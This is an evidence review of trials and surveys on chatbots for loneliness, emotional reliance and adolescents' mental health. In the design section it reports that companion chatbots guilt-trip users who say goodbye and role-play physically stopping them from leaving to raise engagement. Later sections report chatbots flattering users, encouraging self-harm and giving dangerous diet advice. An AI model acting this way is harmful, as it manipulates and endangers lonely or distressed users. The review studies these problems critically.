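Chatbots relieve a bad mood more easily than loneliness. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) assigned 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini and was instructed to listen, show empathy and act as a supportive friend.

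404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that after two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% among both those who texted a chatbot called Sam and those who wrote in a journal. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were in a less negative mood that day after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal.

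Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth does not explain the result. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. A fellow student can also become a friend, and Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students in the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in person before texting, which may have given them an advantage over Sam.

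A longer trial of a commercial companion chatbot also found no benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a measure of belonging and satisfaction with social life) or reported effects on their relationships. The trial also found no evidence that Replika harmed people's social lives.

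Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had helped their relationships, but they did not score higher on social health. Users' reports of how much a companion has helped them may therefore differ from their scores on a standard questionnaire.

*Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a trial with a better result, involving 120 severely lonely students in China. Half followed a detailed plan of conversations and activities with Replika, and half had access to counselling and mental health events. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. But its members probably knew they were receiving the new treatment, and may have answered as they thought the researchers hoped.

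### Why the results differ

| Trial | Chatbot | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish | Waiting list | 6 weeks | More positive feelings, slightly less loneliness |
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Less depression, anxiety and weight concern |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind or ChatGPT | No treatment | 3 weeks | Lower scores on one of two depression measures |
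| Li | Sam | Journal or texting a student | 2 weeks | No more effect on loneliness than the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | 3 weeks | No effect on loneliness or social health |
| Chinese trial reported by Hedrih | Replika with a set plan | Usual support | 5 months | Less loneliness |

The comparison group explains much of the pattern. People on a waiting list know they are missing out, while those with a chatbot expect to improve and have something new to do each day. A journal or a word game provides some of the same routine. In the review by Feng and colleagues, chatbots did not reduce distress significantly more than active alternatives did.

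Trial size matters too. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* in a simple comparison, researchers need roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people in each group. An effect on loneliness as small as Flourish's (0.17) would require about 550 people per group, although measuring each person several times reduces that number. Li had about 100 students per group and Guingrich and Graziano had fewer than 80. Their trials count against a large benefit, but not against one as small as Flourish's.

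Differences in design could also contribute. Sunnie encouraged students to thank, compliment and talk to other people, while Sam offered company. Cachia and colleagues suspect that Sunnie's approach helped reduce loneliness. For depression, Kuta and colleagues' results suggest that a general-purpose assistant can do as well as a specialised one when people have a clear plan for using it, which is different from opening ChatGPT whenever they feel low.

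Trial length seems less important, since about two-thirds of Flourish's extra effect on loneliness had appeared by the second week, when the British Columbia trial ended. More use is not necessarily better. 404 Media notes that in a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier.

People who start out lonelier have more room to improve, which may help explain the Chinese result. Most students in the British Columbia trial were only slightly lonely. Elizabeth Dunn, its senior author, thinks chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults, who have fewer chances to meet others.

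Trials also provide safeguards that ordinary users lack. Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. At that rate, a service with 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 safety interventions and 12,000 corrections over the same period. Flourish's staff reviewed flagged conversations under a clinical psychologist's supervision. The trials therefore tested chatbots with staff oversight, and people who use a similar app without it may not get the same results.

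### When the alternative is no care

The case for chatbots is strongest for people who cannot get other help. Jacobson says that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer ones. For the rest, it is realistic to compare a chatbot with a waiting list, so it matters less that a chatbot might do no better than another activity. People also used Therabot more at times when therapists are rarely available, such as the middle of the night. Even a modest improvement could do a lot of good if it reached millions of untreated people.

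Whether it does depends on how many people use a chatbot instead of getting better help. The average net benefit per user is roughly

*b* − *qB* − *h*

Suppose a chatbot lowers depression scores by three points compared with no care, and human care lowers them by six. Before counting harm from bad replies, the chatbot does good overall if fewer than half of its users would otherwise have received human care. That share will be small in a place with almost no therapists, but it could be much larger where treatment is available and people find it daunting.

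The trials give some idea of *b*, but mostly for people who have more options than the argument assumes. None of the 31 trials in the youth review focused on a low-resource setting or measured cost-effectiveness. About 60% of participants in the Therabot trial had a university degree. Nearly three-quarters were receiving no other treatment, which suggests that such a chatbot can reach untreated people, but the trial does not show how many of them would otherwise have found a therapist later.

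Trials of this size provide even less evidence about rare, serious harm. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents among the 104 people they assigned to a chatbot. When no events occur among *n* people, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is nearly 3%. A harm that affected one user in a thousand would probably not appear in the trial. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, said in 2025 that no generative chatbot was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

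Researchers can test the argument with people who are waiting for care. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial that recruited people on waiting lists for talking therapy in London. The trial assigned two-thirds of them to a chatbot called Wysa and followed everyone for 12 weeks while their standard care continued. A larger trial could also record who later started therapy, who dropped off the list and who came to harm.

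The comparison should also include other cheap forms of support, such as a scripted chatbot or pairing people to text each other. If either works as well as a generative chatbot, a shortage of therapists would not by itself justify the generative chatbot's additional risks.

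## Do people come to rely on chatbots instead of other people?

A chatbot that makes people feel better could still leave them worse off if they stop turning to friends, family or professionals. Heavy users report more reliance on chatbots and less contact with people than light users, but most studies cannot show whether chatbot use caused the difference. The best evidence of an effect comes from an experiment in which a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more likely to say they would discuss personal issues with an AI, though the experiment did not track whether they later did.

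### How researchers measure reliance

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort so much that it displaces other people or is hard to give up. Someone who chats with a companion chatbot for an hour every night may still see friends each weekend and forget the app on holiday. Someone else may use one for only ten minutes a day, but do so instead of making a nightly call to a sister, and panic when the app stops working. Only the second person relies on the chatbot in this sense, so researchers need to measure time spent separately from displacement of other people and difficulty giving the chatbot up.

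| What to measure | Sample question | What else could explain a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | "Character chatbots have become part of my daily routine" | Entertainment or work |
| Attachment | How close do you feel to the chatbot, compared with friends and family? | Fondness that takes nothing from other relationships |
| Displacement of people | How much time do you spend with other people in person? (A low answer suggests displacement) | Illness, shyness or a recent move |
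| Distress when access ends | "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available" | Ordinary disappointment at losing a product |

The two quoted statements come from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a one-year study of Character.AI users. Participants rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). At the start, the average rating was 4.97 for being sorry to lose the chatbots, but 3.54 for feeling out of touch after a break from them. The typical user would have missed the chatbots but could manage without them for a while. The researchers combined these ratings with others, including daily time and pride in using chatbots, into a single "intensity" score. A high score can therefore reflect enthusiasm as well as reliance.

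People seem to become more attached to companion chatbots than to general-purpose assistants. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes research in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. After Replika's maker removed erotic role play, users expressed more sadness and loss on Reddit than ChatGPT users did after OpenAI moved to GPT-5. People who post about such a change are probably among those it upset most.

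### The four-week trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested whether the type of conversation affects reliance. They asked 981 US adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned the topic, which was personal (such as what the participant felt grateful for), non-personal (such as how history shaped technology) or open.

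The study measured emotional dependence, its term for reliance, with questions about craving adapted from a questionnaire on dependence on other people. The questions covered distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. A separate scale measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life. Most people scored low, and the average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 out of 5.

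| Difference after four weeks | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with open topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily time (not assigned) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All these differences are small. The results for voice are also hard to interpret because the researchers adjusted them for time spent, which the voices themselves increased. People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. If extra time causes dependence, the adjustment hides some of the engaging voice's effect. The full effect would be roughly

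−0.11 + 0.10 × (6.16 − 4.35) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of daily time in minutes. If *s* were two minutes, for example, the total would be about −0.02, and the engaging voice's advantage would almost disappear.

The last row of the table matches the common worry about heavy use, and people who spent more time with ChatGPT also socialised less with others. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, but it could not adjust for later events, such as a relationship ending in the second week and leaving someone both lonelier and keener to talk to the chatbot.

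Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The analysis covers only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled participants who kept up the daily conversations and surveys, and they may differ from people who lost interest.

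### How people use ChatGPT outside a trial

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from the same collaboration, studied ordinary use in late 2024. They used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, seeking support or affection towards the chatbot. They also surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, including 1,743 heavy users, who had each ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on at least one day.

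A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, which fits OpenAI's later estimate that heightened attachment is rare. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality, but most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. Because users chose whether to answer the survey, people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to respond.

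Comparing the two studies also shows that data from ordinary use can mislead about causes. On the platform, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where researchers assigned people to voice or text, text conversations were generally more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation may choose voice, so the platform data alone could wrongly suggest that voice makes conversations more emotional. Similarly, heavy use may be linked to reliance because people who already feel a strong need for comfort talk for longer.

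### Choosing an AI and getting one

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on what happens when people do not get the kind of supporter they want. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant, who was a stranger. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of the participants' choices. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and participants knew whether their partner was an AI or a person.

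People who chose an AI and got one rated the conversation highest for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction. Those who wanted a human but got an AI gave it about the same ratings as others gave human listeners, except for somewhat higher satisfaction. A model judge rated the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen it, so the higher ratings seem to come from what people expected or wanted. This casts doubt on general claims that AI gives better emotional support than humans.

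After talking to an AI, 70.1% of people said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI shifts preferences towards it, but their data on participants' choices before the conversation suggest a different emphasis.

| Assigned partner | Chose an AI before | Chose an AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
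| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Preference for AI rose by about two percentage points after a conversation with an AI, but fell by about 17 after a conversation with a stranger. The wording of the question changed slightly, so the before-and-after comparison is approximate. Still, most of the difference seems to come from people liking human listeners more after talking to one. Participants found the strangers much less judgemental than they had expected, and fear of judgement had been one of the main reasons for choosing an AI.

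The paper's fourth study provides clearer evidence of a shift towards AI. It uses data from the same 981-person trial, so it is not separate evidence, but it looks at a different outcome. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
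|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Holidays would have affected all three groups alike, so a group without a chatbot is less necessary for this comparison. After the researchers adjusted for initial preferences, people assigned to personal topics had about three times the odds of choosing an AI at the end, and 44% lower odds of choosing a human, compared with people assigned to non-personal topics.

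Participants only stated their preferences, and nobody checked whom they turned to in the following months. Most people in every group were still willing to talk to a human. The personal group also scored lower on emotional dependence than the open group, even though its preference for AI rose. People can become more willing to confide in a chatbot without craving it, so a questionnaire about craving could miss the early stages of chatbots replacing other people.

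### Whether loneliness comes before or after

Surveys may find that chatbot users are lonely because lonely people turn to chatbots or because chatbots make people lonelier. To separate these explanations, researchers need to follow the same people and test whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use, and whether use predicts later loneliness. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn did this over 12 months with adults in four English-speaking countries. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that they found signs of both. Lonely people may seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. Following people over time helps establish which came first, but a third cause, such as losing a job, could still lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

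*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led survey of 1,131 adult Character.AI users, found that people with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. People who used chatbots this way reported lower well-being than other users, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot to them. This link was no stronger among people with few confidants than among people with many. Using chatbots for companionship also did not appear to make up for having few confidants.

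Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) gives a different account, in which intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. The published figures point the other way. In the survey's model of intensity and social networks, the expected change in well-being for each standard deviation of extra intensity is

0.25 − 0.11*N*

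where *N* is the size of a person's network, in standard deviations above or below the average. For someone with a small network (*N* = −1) the figure is 0.36, and for someone with a large one (*N* = 1) it is 0.14. Intense use in general therefore went with higher well-being, particularly for people with few confidants. The intensity score includes pride in using chatbots, which may partly explain this. The warning about companionship applies to a narrower group, the 11.8% who named it as their main reason for using Character.AI.

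The one-year study surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users at the start and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Intensive users tended to remain intensive, and a year later they used chatbots more for companionship and disclosed more to them. This is consistent with people coming to rely on chatbots out of habit, even if they did not start out looking for a companion.

The evidence that chatbots displaced people is weaker than the study's subtitle suggests. *Living with AI Companions* reports that sustained use predicts lower well-being through less human interaction. At follow-up, one standard deviation more intensive use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. One standard deviation more in-person time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through in-person time:

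−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The association is very small, and its direction is uncertain because the researchers measured in-person time only at follow-up, when they also measured current chatbot use and well-being. Someone whose friends had moved away might have turned to chatbots afterwards. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later once the analysis included earlier well-being and later use.

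Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Only 37% of participants returned, largely because many had left the recruitment platform. Intensive users were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but other differences may remain.

The samples in Stanford's survey and at the start of its one-year study probably overlap, so it is safer to treat the results as two analyses of much the same group than as independent findings. Both studies used the survey platform Prolific to recruit US native English speakers who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked with at least three chatbots. The recruitment periods overlapped, and the samples were almost identical in gender and length of use.

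### How design can encourage people to stay

Companion apps often earn money from the time people spend on them, which gives their makers a reason to discourage users from leaving. In the 2025 study *Emotional manipulation by AI companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues report that all five major platforms they audited used emotional pressure when a user said goodbye. Some chatbots made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), and others role-played physically stopping the user from leaving. In an experiment with members of the general public, such replies significantly increased engagement.

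De Freitas suggests that guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye work because people want to care for someone who seems upset. A user who closes the app loses a source of comfort and also seems to abandon a companion in need. This could make leaving particularly hard for someone already attached to the chatbot, though De Freitas presents that as a prediction to test. Sending a few more messages after a goodbye also doesn't mean that users are giving up their friends. But making users feel guilty doesn't comfort them, so a company could remove these replies without making the chatbot less supportive.

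Other features are harder to judge because they also make support better. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people spent 11% more time each day with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but did not become more dependent. Shi and colleagues found that participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards. But people who shared more problems also shifted towards AI, and they would naturally receive more validation, so the validation may not have caused the shift. Making a chatbot cold might discourage reliance but fail the people who need comfort.

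### When reliance is reasonable

People also take comfort from pets, diaries and familiar television programmes, and few consider that a disorder. De Freitas argues that attachment to a chatbot can be beneficial, and that companies should focus on not exploiting it rather than on preventing it. Someone who is housebound, or awake when nobody will answer the phone, may not be using a chatbot in place of another person. Many people can also stop using chatbots. In the one-year study, 108 of the 439 returning participants had given up Character.AI, and those who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to continue.

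This defence is convincing when the realistic alternative is being alone. The finding that companionship did not make up for a small network does not refute it, because the survey cannot show how the same people would have felt without the chatbot, and they might have been unhappier. But users may misjudge the long-term effects. Talayeh Aledavood, a researcher quoted in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, says the effects of companions depend heavily on context and warns against assuming that what feels good now will help later.

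The defence is weaker when other people are available. Talking to a chatbot requires nothing in return, while a friendship takes effort from both sides. On any one evening, it may be sensible to tell the chatbot about a bad day instead of ringing a tired friend. But after a year of such evenings, the friend may have stopped ringing too, and may also have lost someone to talk to. The company can also change or withdraw the chatbot at any time. Losing touch with people is therefore a better warning sign than spending many hours chatting.

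A good experience with another person may counteract a growing reliance on chatbots. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, five minutes with a stranger made people more willing to confide in a human. In the British Columbia trial, texting another student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. A chatbot could use what a user tells it to suggest whom they might call and help them work out what to say. If this worked, the user might spend less time with the chatbot, which would reduce revenue for a company that earns money from engagement.

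## Which adolescents turn to chatbots in distress, and what do they report?

By late 2025, about one in six Americans aged 12 to 17 had asked a chatbot for advice when upset, and most young users had told nobody about it. These users are more likely than their classmates to be lonely or seriously distressed. Many find the help useful, but many also say a chatbot has treated them badly. Almost all of this evidence comes from one-time questionnaires, so it cannot show whether distress leads to chatbot use or the reverse.

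### How many do so

RAND, a US research institute, has run two national surveys on young people's use of AI for advice when distressed. In February and March 2025, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*) asked 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever turned to generative AI for advice because they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% said yes. In November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*) asked 1,009 people a similar question, and 19.2% said yes, which corresponds to about 8 million people nationally. Part of the rise may not be real, because the researchers added stress to the list of feelings in the second survey and drew respondents from one panel instead of two.

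The published figures also allow an estimate for minors alone. People aged 18 to 21 made up 40.4% of the second sample after weighting, and 24.1% of them had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice. The share among those aged 12 to 17 was therefore about

(19.2 − 0.404 × 24.1) / 0.596 ≈ 15.9%

The same calculation for the first survey gives 7.8%. Use seems to have roughly doubled among minors, while it barely changed among 18- to 21-year-olds (22.2% to 24.1%). But the first survey included only 147 people in the older group, so its split by age is uncertain.

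Regular use did not grow. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the first survey to 42.8% in the second. As a share of all respondents, these monthly users went from 8.6% (0.131 × 0.655) to 8.2% (0.192 × 0.428), so the increase in overall use came from people who sought advice less than once a month.

In the second survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Another 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These figures come from fewer than 200 users, so the margin of error is at least seven percentage points. Users were asked only whether they had told anyone about using the chatbot, so a girl who told her mother about a panic attack, but not that she had discussed it with ChatGPT, would count as having told nobody.

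### Why other surveys give 12% or 72%

Surveys that sound alike have produced very different figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, gives one of the lowest. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, gives the highest. The figure from Common Sense Media's later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), falls in between.

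| Survey | Ages | What counted as use | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 12–21 | Asking a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | About 32% |
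| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | 13–17 | Using an AI companion for any purpose | 72% |

The 72% figure covers any use of AI companions, not just emotional support. Robb and Mann told respondents that AI companions were "like digital friends or characters" and gave examples that included chatting about their day and role-playing with fictional characters. ChatGPT counted if a teenager used it as a companion. A teenager who had joked once with a fictional character on Character.AI could therefore answer yes. Asked what they used companions for, 12% of all respondents chose emotional or mental health support, the same share as in the Pew survey.

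Even the 72% figure may overstate companion use. Michael Robb told Education Week that some teenagers might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*). Also, about a third of the respondents (341 of 1,060) came from a panel that did not recruit at random (EMARKETER, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes*).

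The 32% figure is for the whole sample. Among the 86% who used AI, it was 37%. "Personal problems" can include a minor quarrel, so this question covers more than distress. Asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of respondents chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot, although the chatbot figure rose to 14% among those who were often lonely. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives a much higher figure for AI use. It reports that nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, but this could include students who used it for homework on a bad day.

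Some survey figures include the behaviour of people the respondents know. Fox News reports that in a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, nearly one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had used AI for a romantic relationship. If each student could answer for themselves and 20 friends, a rate of about 1% would produce that result (1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.19). Later accounts have repeated the figure as the share of teenagers who had such relationships themselves.

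### Who they are

In the second RAND survey, use was more common among older respondents, girls and young women (25.0%), and people who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months (27.7%). Most users had not done so, though. People who had spoken to a doctor were 21.1% of all respondents and only about 30% of users (0.211 × 27.7 / 19.2).

The largest study of young people's distress and chatbot use surveyed 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12 between May 2025 and March 2026. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 21% had used AI for help with feelings or relationships. Of these students, 57.7% had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. The students who had used AI for this help also felt lonelier and less sure that they mattered to other people. Girls,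 gender-diverse students and students who were not white were more likely to use AI this way, according to Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids*.

Chatbot use is still a poor way to identify students in difficulty. The share of seriously distressed students who had turned to AI was about

(0.211 × 0.577) / (0.211 × 0.577 + 0.789 × 0.292) ≈ 35%

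A teacher who looked only for emotional use of AI would therefore miss about two-thirds of them. The study also measured distress with a questionnaire that has a clinical cut-off, rather than by diagnosis, and more than a third of all the students scored above the cut-off.

Emotional problems were about twice as common among the students who used AI for support as among those who didn't. After the researchers adjusted for loneliness, a sense of mattering, demographics and use of AI for schoolwork, emotional problems were 26% more common. Much of the difference therefore overlaps with other differences between the two groups, particularly in how connected they feel to other people.

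### A friend-like chatbot and a plain one

Adolescents with weaker relationships may also prefer a different kind of chatbot. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 US adolescents aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, two short conversations generated with GPT-4.5. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to talk to them. The friend-like chatbot says that it cares and is "always here to listen". The plain one is polite, describes what many students feel, and mentions that AI has no feelings.

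| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Plain | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Adolescents rated the friend-like chatbot as emotionally closer than the other chatbot (3.62 out of 5, against 2.83) and more humanlike (4.03 against 3.30), and they trusted it slightly more (3.95 against 3.64).

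Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles about equally helpful, but their averages suggest otherwise. The friend-like chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the plain one 3.88. If the two ratings were unrelated, the difference in standard errors would be

(4.29 − 3.88) / √((1.04² + 1.14²) / 284) ≈ 4.5

where 1.04 and 1.14 are the standard deviations. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large. The researchers' own test adjusted for background characteristics and fell just short of significance. If adolescents do find a warm style more useful, removing it would have a cost.

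Adolescents who preferred the friend-like style scored about half a standard deviation lower on family relationships and about 0.6 standard deviations higher on anxiety than those who preferred the plain style. They did not have significantly more depressive symptoms. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the plain style, so these comparisons depend on a small group. The average scores of those who preferred the friend-like style were fairly close to the norm for their age, so most of them were not in serious difficulty.

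The participants only read the conversations, which concerned an everyday problem. The plain chatbot differed in several ways at once. It was cooler in tone, avoided speaking as "I" and stated that AI has no feelings. Kim and colleagues did not test a warm chatbot that makes clear it is not a person. Such a chatbot might keep the appeal and cause less confusion.

### What young people say about the support

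In the second RAND survey, 91.7% of users called the advice helpful, but most of them chose "somewhat helpful" and only 25.0% chose "very helpful". McBain and colleagues caution that users may be responding to flattery. Interviews give a better idea of what users liked and disliked.

Caroline Figueroa and collaborators at Stanford and Hopelab, an organisation that works on young people's mental health, spoke to 48 people aged 14 to 22. The participants valued chatbots because they were available, seemed less judgmental than people, and sometimes gave more concrete advice. One teenager who advised on an Arizona State University study argued that AI costs less than a therapist and can reach people who may not seek support.

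Bad support often meant advice that did not fit the person. One girl told a chatbot that a class was stressing her and hoped for encouragement, but it suggested she might quit. Another teenager, whose heart was racing, asked Snapchat's chatbot for help and got a list of suggestions, but trying to breathe calmly did not work. Some interviewees also described dangerous health advice, including very restrictive diets.

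Several young people complained that chatbots agreed with them too readily. When one young adult described minor conflicts, the chatbot quickly concluded that the other person was "mistreating" them. A teenage girl said, "what I need is critical advice." Others worried about their own habits. One young woman thought she might be more comfortable speaking about her feelings if she didn't have AI and couldn't "hide behind a robot".

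In the interviews Figueroa reports, some adolescents wanted chatbots to challenge them more and give shorter answers, while others wanted conversations to feel more like texting a friend. Figueroa's report focuses on risks, so its examples are more negative than a general account of the interviews would be. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of adolescents who used AI companions said they had applied a social skill in real life that they had practised with AI, most often starting a conversation.

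### Reports of harm

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study online harm to young people, asked 3,466 US adolescents aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 47.1% described at least one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

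The university describes the 47.1% both as a share of chatbot users and as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, treats it as a share of users. Since 60.2% of the sample had used a chatbot, that would be about 28% of the sample. If the self-harm figure also refers to users, it would be about 9% of the sample.

The same adolescents must have reported many of the harms. Gallagher's breakdown includes uncomfortable requests for personal information (32.3%) and feeling manipulated or pressured (23.1%), and 17% said a chatbot had shared false information about them. If these three harms and the two about self-harm and suicide had occurred independently, the share reporting at least one of the five would have been

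1 − (0.677 × 0.769 × 0.83 × 0.853 × 0.87) ≈ 68%

The actual figure for all 13 harms was much lower. One explanation is that a minority of adolescents have many bad experiences, perhaps because they use riskier apps or talk to chatbots for longer. Another is that some respondents tick "yes" carelessly or as a joke. If one in 20 ticked "yes" to every question, a true rate of 10% would appear as 14.5%.

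Some other results raise a serious possibility that respondents gave inaccurate answers. Boys were more likely than girls to report using chatbots for emotional support, the opposite of the pattern in the RAND and Ontario surveys. Nearly half of users (49.2%) gave emotional support as a reason for using chatbots. They make up about 30% of the whole sample, more than double Pew's figure. Thirteen-year-olds reported many of the harms more often than older teenagers did, which could reflect real vulnerability or less careful answers.

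Honest answers can also be hard to interpret. A chatbot that "encouraged" self-harm might have urged it directly, played a suicidal character in a story or failed to object to something the user said. Without transcripts, researchers cannot tell these apart. The reports are plausible, since chatbots sometimes encouraged self-harm in real chat logs from adults with delusions. But we can't tell how often chatbots encourage self-harm from the 14.7% of adolescents who say it happened to them.

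Self-report can also miss harm. Adolescents may be too embarrassed to mention an experience or may not recognise it as harmful, and someone who no longer uses the internet or has died cannot answer. But for some questions, the person's own view is the best evidence available, such as whether a teenager felt manipulated, which matters whatever the chatbot wrote. Robb and Mann found that 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen something they thought was not OK or not meant for their age.

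### Why adolescence might increase the risk

Suppose a 14-year-old learns her friends have a group chat without her. She tells a chatbot, which responds sympathetically and says her friends are treating her badly. She feels better and does not speak to her friends. The argument that this is riskier for her than for an adult has four parts, and the evidence varies from one part to another.

Research on adolescent development has found that adolescents are especially sensitive to acceptance and rejection by their peers, so a listener that never rejects them may be very appealing. The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some support to this idea, since adolescents with poorer relationships preferred the friend-like chatbot. But lonely adults also seek company from chatbots, and nobody has shown that the attraction is stronger in adolescents.

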